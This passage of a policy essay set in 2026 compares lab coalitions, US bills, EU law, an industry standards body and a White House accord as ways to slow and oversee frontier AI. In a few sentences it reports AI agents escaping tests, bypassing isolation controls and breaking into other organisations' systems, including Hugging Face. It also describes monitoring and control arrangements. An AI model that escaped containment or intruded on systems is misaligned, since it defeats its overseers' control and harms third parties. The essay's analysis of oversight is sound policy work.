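| Coalition's pace, compared with the outsider's | Months until the outsider catches up | Progress the coalition makes, in months at full pace | Extra time gained for safety work, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop (k = 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Four-fifths (k = 0.8) | 15 | 12 | 3 |

A gentle slowdown keeps the coalition in front for much longer than a sharp one, which may be what its members care about most, but both gain the same three months for safety work, the length of the coalition's lead. At four-fifths of full pace, the coalition takes 15 months to do 12 months' work. At half pace, it takes six months to do three months' work.

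This is a problem for Amodei, who hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A coalition with a three-month lead can't gain that much time and stay ahead unless the outsiders slow down too. Anthropic's six-week delay alone could use up about half of such a lead if it set all of the company's research back by six weeks and no rival slowed down.

Outsiders copy the leaders by reading their research and training models on their outputs, which the calculation leaves out. If half of an outsider's pace depends on the leaders' progress, the outsider drops to three-quarters pace when the coalition drops to half. The gap then shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, so the lead lasts 12 months instead of six, and the coalition gains six months for safety work instead of three. If outsiders could make no progress without the leaders, the coalition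 could go as slowly as it liked without losing its lead.

A slowdown might also help the outsiders. Customers, investors and frustrated researchers could move to them. If this made an outsider a fifth faster, a coalition moving at four-fifths of the outsider's original pace would lose its three-month lead in seven and a half months instead of 15. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, so the three-month gain in the table is a starting point and could be too high or too low.

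### What China would have to accept

A longer slowdown therefore depends on China. Amodei argues that either side "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

The comparison applies to a limit that both sides observe. If the United States and China each halve their pace, neither loses its place, and the leading country gives up only the larger advantage it would have gained from a faster race. A coalition that slows down alone can't rely on this comparison, because each month it gains for safety still shortens its lead by a month.

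According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get rival governments to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. He considers a speed limit on AI that improves itself the least likely agreement, but the labs need it most because it is the only one that would directly slow the race.

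American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That understanding resembles the narrow bans that Amodei considers feasible, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. In September 2026 President Trump opposed pacing even for American labs, and Amodei acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be difficult.

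The labs' own proposals may have made cooperation with China more difficult. In June their leaders asked the G7 to form a coalition without China. In a policy essay the same month, Amodei treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies, according to The Decoder. His September plan would have asked China to cooperate on safety, while he promised American readers that pacing need not sacrifice their country's lead. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to stay in second place. Altman and Brockman's thresholds would let a country that was behind catch up to the limit, which might make them easier for China to accept but harder for Washington.

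### When the signatories leave

An agreement among lab leaders also depends on their staying in office. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the company went through two interim chief executives before he returned five days later. A rival that had made a private agreement with him would have had to find out whether each of them meant to keep it.

The signatories of the 2023 proposal to cap the growth of AI capability did not all stay at OpenAI either. Sutskever left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led the company's work on controlling superintelligence with him. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Altman and Brockman stayed and returned to the idea of shared limits in 2026. But for a rival deciding whether to rely on OpenAI,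 the departure of the people who would have enforced a limit matters as much as Altman and Brockman's renewed support for the idea.

A company can also drop a promise while the leader who made it is still in charge. Amodei led Anthropic both when it made a unilateral commitment to pause and when it abandoned that commitment. According to Quartz, the company explained the change as a response to a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

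Supporters of an agreement can answer that it would not have to last long. If the most dangerous period is the next year or two, the present heads may well stay in office throughout it, and an imperfect agreement now could be worth more than a durable one that arrives too late. This is the best reason to prefer an agreement to a law, at least at first. But the agreement would also be hardest to keep during that period. As Favaro and Clark write, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and that lead becomes more valuable as AI becomes more capable.

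The heads could reduce this danger by making the agreement between their companies instead of between themselves. A written contract would bind their successors, if competition law allowed it. It would have to state what triggers a slowdown and what ends it, and name someone with the power to settle disputes. The labs would then rely on standing rules and the person who applied them, and much less on trust between Altman and Amodei.

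## The case for binding law and a public regulator

A contract among developers binds only those that sign it, but a law also binds a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated or hopes to profit while its rivals hold back. Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI has publicly committed to slowing down, and if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, neither has a reason to.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, does not expect better chief executives to solve the problem. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but expects good intentions to give way to commercial ones. He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. A successor would inherit the same investors and competitors. Karpf thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change what makes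 money.

Another argument for binding law is democratic, and it would hold even if every lab head were wise and honest. The public bears much of the risk from frontier AI but did not choose the people who decide how much risk to take. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and they wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory safety standards.

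Amodei accepts much of this. In a post on X in August 2026, he answered the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused him of wanting to concentrate power in a few companies and the government. He compared regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. At their best, he wrote, "institutions can vest power in ideas rather than people". A judge has to apply rules that existed before the case, and another judge can overturn the result, but nobody can appeal against an understanding between two chief executives.

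Karpf and Amodei both want regulation but disagree about who should design it. Karpf says Amodei has only supported rules that give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

### How a law would reassure a rival

A law can give a lab in an assurance game the information it needs about its rivals. The law imposes the same duty on every frontier developer, which makes clear what precautions they must all take. Inspectors can then check whether each lab has taken them, so no lab has to judge its rivals from rumours and press statements.

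Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He thinks evaluators invited by a lab would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Senator Adam Schiff likes the idea of independent monitors, but argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation must require them at every company.

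In a prisoner's dilemma, information alone is not enough to prevent cheating, so the law has to remove the gain from it. A fine may be too small to do this. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, or about 11 days' sales for a company with steady revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that by skipping a test could pay the fine and still profit. A 50% chance of getting caught would halve the fine's deterrent effect.

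Fast growth weakens such a fine further. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. A fine of three per cent of a year's revenue at the old pace would be at most about $280 million, which is less than two days' revenue at the new pace.

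A power to block a model is stronger because it takes away the sales that made cheating worthwhile. American officials have already had to improvise one. In 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Rep. Ted Lieu's office called this use of the law awkward and says it shut the models down, while Kahn describes a temporary restriction in June on foreign access to Fable 5. Congress wrote export law to control what goes abroad, and that law gives officials no standard for deciding whether a model is safe to use at home.

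### Four American texts and one European law

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress or in draft in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds the bill that Anthropic circulated privately and the EU's rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks).

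| Text | Common duty | Who inspects | Who can block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | The government | Proposed in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval | New in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
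| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluation for catastrophic risk, without government safety standards | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | Unpublished draft, under revision |
| EU AI Act | Assessment and reduction of serious risks | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The European Commission, within the EU | In force |

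The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defined catastrophic risk partly by the scale of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. ARI complained that the July version let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The July version would also have overridden state laws immediately, although its system of private evaluators would take years to set up.

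Trahan's revision addresses both complaints. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined the new one, so the stronger version may be less likely to pass.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. No lab could then beat a rival to market by releasing an unapproved model. But a rule about release does not by itself stop a lab from gaining an advantage by using an unreleased model to build its next one.

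Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill's outline includes civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face might have been able to claim damages from OpenAI. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, because one of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican.

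Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would do much less to reassure a rival. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm the model might do if it stayed in use.

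The draft would also have stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards later. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security, and with provisions on containment failures and automated research that the FRONTIER Act lacked.

Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. After the Pentagon's supply-chain label and the Commerce Department's export restriction, it might well fear that officials with the power to block models would use it against their political opponents. But Congress could let the regulator act first and give the developer a quick appeal. A dangerous model would then stay out of use during the dispute, whereas under Anthropic's draft the developer could presumably keep using it until a judge ruled.

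The EU's AI Act is the only one of the five that is already law. It places extra duties on developers whose models pose what it calls systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such a risk. These developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to examine models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine their developers.

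The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can act against dangerous products but not against dangerous experiments like the one that led to the July escape.

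### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an early outline of possible legislation, with five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models. Anthropic has long supported this for models on commercial release, and California law already requires some of it.
- Developers must submit to testing and auditing.
- Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
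- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

The last two go well beyond what Amodei proposed in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei left stricter measures for a time when AI looked more like weaponisable nuclear material than an aeroplane.

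He also changed Anthropic's position on state laws. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with strong approval, he wrote that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". States should be free to go further in most areas, and companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm if they fail to take reasonable care. This is narrower than the liability the SAFE AI Act seems to propose, since an injured party would have to show that the developer was careless.

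Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the five principles because it is the only one that deals directly with pacing. If Amodei supports it, he will weaken Karpf's charge that he wants only rules that suit his company.

### Whether a law can arrive in time

Amodei has compared legislators to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act.

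Congress's record in 2026 supports him. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had three more, including Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, but no timetable for voting on them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, according to Hashim and colleagues.

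Even a quick vote on the SAFE AI Act might still be too late. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, well after the point when Amodei fears AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

Some delays are avoidable, though. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, and Congress could make other parts take effect as quickly. Congress also moves faster in a crisis. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request. But it might act this quickly on AI only after a disaster. An agreement among the labs could cover the months before a law took effect, and companies that expected the law would have less to lose by complying early.

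President Trump, who publicly rejected a slowdown in September, is a harder obstacle. He can veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. If a bill did become law, his Commerce Secretary would decide whether to use it. All three bills would allow the government to block a model but would not require it to, so an administration that wanted faster development could leave the power unused.

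There are already doubts about the independence of the officials who would do the work. Staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A rival lab would not be very reassured by an inspection if it suspected that the White House had influenced the result. Congress could reduce this problem by stating when the regulator must act and requiring it to publish its reasons.

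### Whether regulators would know enough

Amodei favoured only disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024, partly because regulators often know less than the companies they supervise. Nobody then knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He would let either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection do the testing.

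Private evaluators and public regulators both need skilled people. Karpf points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply to work for Anthropic. He makes this argument against private evaluators, but it also applies to civil servants, since the main US government pay scale stops at about $200,000.

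The July version of the FRONTIER Act did little about this. It gave a new official 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A critique on LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, noted that the bill authorised no funding for the official's office, gave it no special power to hire and let it charge very few fees. Congress can correct these drafting faults. It could let the regulator pay staff more than other agencies do, raise the money from the developers, and bar evaluators from joining a company soon after inspecting it.

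A regulator also needs less knowledge than the developer if the developer has to prove that its system is safe. An aviation authority, for example, asks the manufacturer for evidence that a design is safe and checks that evidence, but does not design aircraft itself. This works less well for AI, because engineers understand why aeroplanes fail much better than anyone understands why an AI model misbehaves.

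### Who would shape the rules

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of attempting this by using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow. Karpf expects the opposite form of capture, in which the industry obtains weak rules that place little burden on it.

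Amodei answers Sacks by pointing out that SB 53, the California frontier AI law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. Amodei would also slow only the very best models, leaving challengers free to catch up. The July version of the FRONTIER Act similarly covered only developers that spent heavily on AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

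Sacks also warned of a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow many rules. Large chains probably find those rules easier to follow than smaller ones do, which is a real drawback of regulation, but most diners accept it for safer food.

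The leaked bill is better evidence for Karpf than for Sacks. Anthropic circulated a draft with evaluators who certify themselves and a regulator that has to go to court, whereas a company that wanted to burden its competitors would have proposed demanding tests and a powerful regulator. The episode also shows how the public can resist capture. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws. By December none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

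A private agreement among the labs would face much less of this scrutiny, because the companies would write all of it and the public might never see the text.

### What national law can do about other countries

Sacks argues that a regulator would handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn answers that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Those laws show that Beijing is willing to regulate AI companies, but a labelling rule does not slow research.

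Law can reach some foreign developers through their sales. The EU's rules cover American companies that want European customers, much as its rules on hazardous substances changed how manufacturers elsewhere made electronics. But this has little effect on a developer that does not need the market or that releases open-weight models. To slow Chinese developers, Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips.

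A domestic law would also help with the international agreement that a longer slowdown needs. An American president who offered to limit the pace of AI could not keep the promise without the legal power to restrain American companies. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask whether that power existed.

Some dangerous systems would probably escape any such law. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) therefore add usefully to the case for regulating developers. They want governments to reform their institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Hospitals, banks and software companies that can withstand an attack are safer whoever built the attacking model, and they do not have to trust any lab or wait for China to act.

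The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If so, legislators have more time than Amodei fears, and a careful law that takes effect in 2028 could still be useful. If Amodei is right about the timing, few institutions could adapt soon enough, and developers would need to slow down before Congress required it.

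## The case for a standards body run by the developers

The developers could also set up their own regulator without waiting for Congress. The regulator's staff, rules and budget would remain if Altman or Amodei stepped down. Such a body, usually called a self-regulatory organisation, sets and enforces rules for the firms that fund it, sometimes under a public regulator. Demis Hassabis proposed one for frontier AI in July 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning one.

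Most of the people who can test a frontier model well already work for the developers, and a standards body funded by those developers can pay them more than a government agency can. It can also rewrite its tests every few months. But firms that pay for their own inspectors have an interest in lenient ones. Self-regulation has had very different results in other industries, so a good deal depends on how the body is designed.

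### How American brokers regulate themselves

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes.

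With narrow exceptions, US law requires brokerage firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. FINRA drafts the rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator, must approve most of them. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms and can demand their records. If a firm breaks a rule, FINRA can fine it, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or expel it. An expelled firm loses its business with the public.

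A firm penalized by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably may not expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. So even after decades of practice, FINRA's heaviest penalty depends on a public agency.

Critics think FINRA is too soft on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has made this complaint repeatedly. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, says that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

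FINRA's largest fine was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year, but at its August 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in $57 million in less than eight hours.

### Three lab leaders, three models

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body that would choose benchmarks for identifying frontier models. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. All other models would be exempt. At first, frontier labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone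 could deploy it in the United States.

The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Industry would provide most of the money. In his essay, Hassabis puts independent experts and open-source representatives on the board but does not say how many. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority and said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. He also expected labs to want the "frontier" label for its prestige. That seems optimistic, since a lab with a very capable model can get the same prestige by publishing its scores.

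Amodei's June plan differs mainly in who decides. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the lab leaders' proposals by the agencies they are based on. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration, and his agency could block releases from the day it opened. Altman prefers the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' civil nuclear programmes to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. His US-led forum would certify countries as well as companies, and any that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

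Altman's plan is mostly compatible with the other two, since a country could have either kind of domestic regulator and still join his forum. Hassabis and Amodei mainly want to restrain companies that sell in the United States, while Altman mainly wants other governments to accept the same standards. Hassabis and Amodei disagree more sharply with each other over voluntary testing, because a lab that fails a voluntary test can still release its model.

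Hassabis's proposal won unusual praise from his competitors. Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". Kahn reports that even David Sacks, who has opposed anything resembling a licence for AI, saw merit in it. This support makes the plan easier to bring about than Amodei's. But each of them may have imagined a different body, since the essay includes both a voluntary testing service and a compulsory licence, and Hassabis gives no date for moving from one to the other.

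The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, accepts the practical reasons for starting with volunteers but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. The American electricity industry shows how slow the shift to compulsory rules can be without one. After a major blackout in 1965, utilities formed a council that wrote voluntary standards for grid reliability. Congress gave such standards the force of law only in 2005, two years after another blackout cut power to about 50 million people. The council's successor, which is overseen by a federal regulator, can now fine a utility more than $1 million a day.

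A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. It would not have prevented the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which happened during testing. Hassabis partly allows for this by writing that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the situation became serious enough. If competition law permitted it, efforts to pace development would then have a permanent staff and a procedure.

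### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks the US government seemed ready to support such a body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The labs had reason to welcome the plan, because officials had just used improvised measures to hold back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a permanent regulator could treat them more predictably. But the SEC's powers concern securities, so Congress would probably have had to pass a law before the new regulator could keep an unsafe model off the market.

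The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objected publicly, according to the Chinese journalist 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Gold (2026) noted in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

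Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a safety standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he compares this to the way airlines help each other with safety.

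On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
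- spelling out how each lab should carry out the voluntary safety promises it has already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The third function, agreeing on what the labs' promises mean, could matter more than it sounds. Labs have often worded their promises so loosely that nobody can tell whether they have kept them. With an agreed interpretation, rivals could at least see when a lab had broken one.

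The founders had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre already does some of this work, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The founders had not settled membership either. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards if their models reached the threshold. The founders also had not set out any enforcement powers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

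Candidates for the leading posts reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some of these candidates had not heard from the group. The names suggest that the founders wanted credibility with both political parties and with safety researchers, but a respected head could do little with a body that had no power over its members. By early December there was no public sign that the authority had opened.

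Three of the new authority's intended members already belong to a joint safety organisation. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes advice on good practice, supports safety research and helps its members share information about threats, but it does not inspect or penalise them. Unlike the Forum, the new authority would certify auditors and perhaps run tests, so that someone other than the developer would judge whether a model met the standard. Without enforcement powers, it would resemble the Forum more than FINRA. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating another organisation.

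### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after that report, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "AI". The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. Two of them had helped to stop a regulator that summer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

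1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow its intentions, during both training and use. It also has controls to stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

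The layers resemble the way a large company controls its accounts. One advantage over Hassabis's proposal is that they apply during training as well as before release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, observes that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. For example, OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, but the model that attacked Hugging Face bypassed it.

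The Accord is voluntary in that it creates no legal duty and no penalty. Each company chooses its own auditor, writes its own minimum standards and can withdraw. Trump called the document "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows that laws or regulations might eventually follow. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

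A company that ignored the Accord might still suffer for it. The administration buys AI and controls exports, and it has already used both powers against Anthropic. Shareholders or a consumer protection agency could also sue a company that falsely claimed to have complied. These are real deterrents, but whether the government would act depends on who is president, and a lawsuit would penalize the false claim rather than the unsafe conduct.

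The companies set deadlines for their promises on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each will have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the fourth layer, the board committee, is weaker. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January. Outsiders can see which companies miss these deadlines, but none of them requires an auditor to finish an audit or a company to publish it.

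The Accord also does not define who may be an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could both comply with it through assessments of very different quality. An audit firm might even audit controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. The Standards Authority's plan to certify auditors would help fill it, if the authority opens and Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI accept its certificates.

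### What happened when chemical companies policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American manufacturers' trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. From the late 1980s every member had to accept its principles, and later its codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling dangerous processes. But during the 1990s members assessed their own progress, and the association used no explicit penalties against those that fell short.

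In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities that belonged to some 1,500 companies. They weighted each release by its toxicity, compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of its size in the same industry, and combined the results for each company.

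Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. The programme could have done a lot of good by improving these companies, but after it began, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Members shared the benefit of a better public image whether or not they spent money on cleaner plants, so each could leave the spending to others.

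Companies chose whether to join the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with a longer run of data (1988 to 2001). They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

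The same two economists had more hopeful results on accidents, where membership appeared to prevent about three a year for every 100 plants. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If that is right, a weak AI standards body might be quite good at preventing embarrassing failures that drive away a developer's customers. It would be much worse at preventing harm that falls mainly on outsiders and may not show for years.

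### How nuclear operators inspect each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A similar fault had occurred at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier without disaster, but its lessons had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

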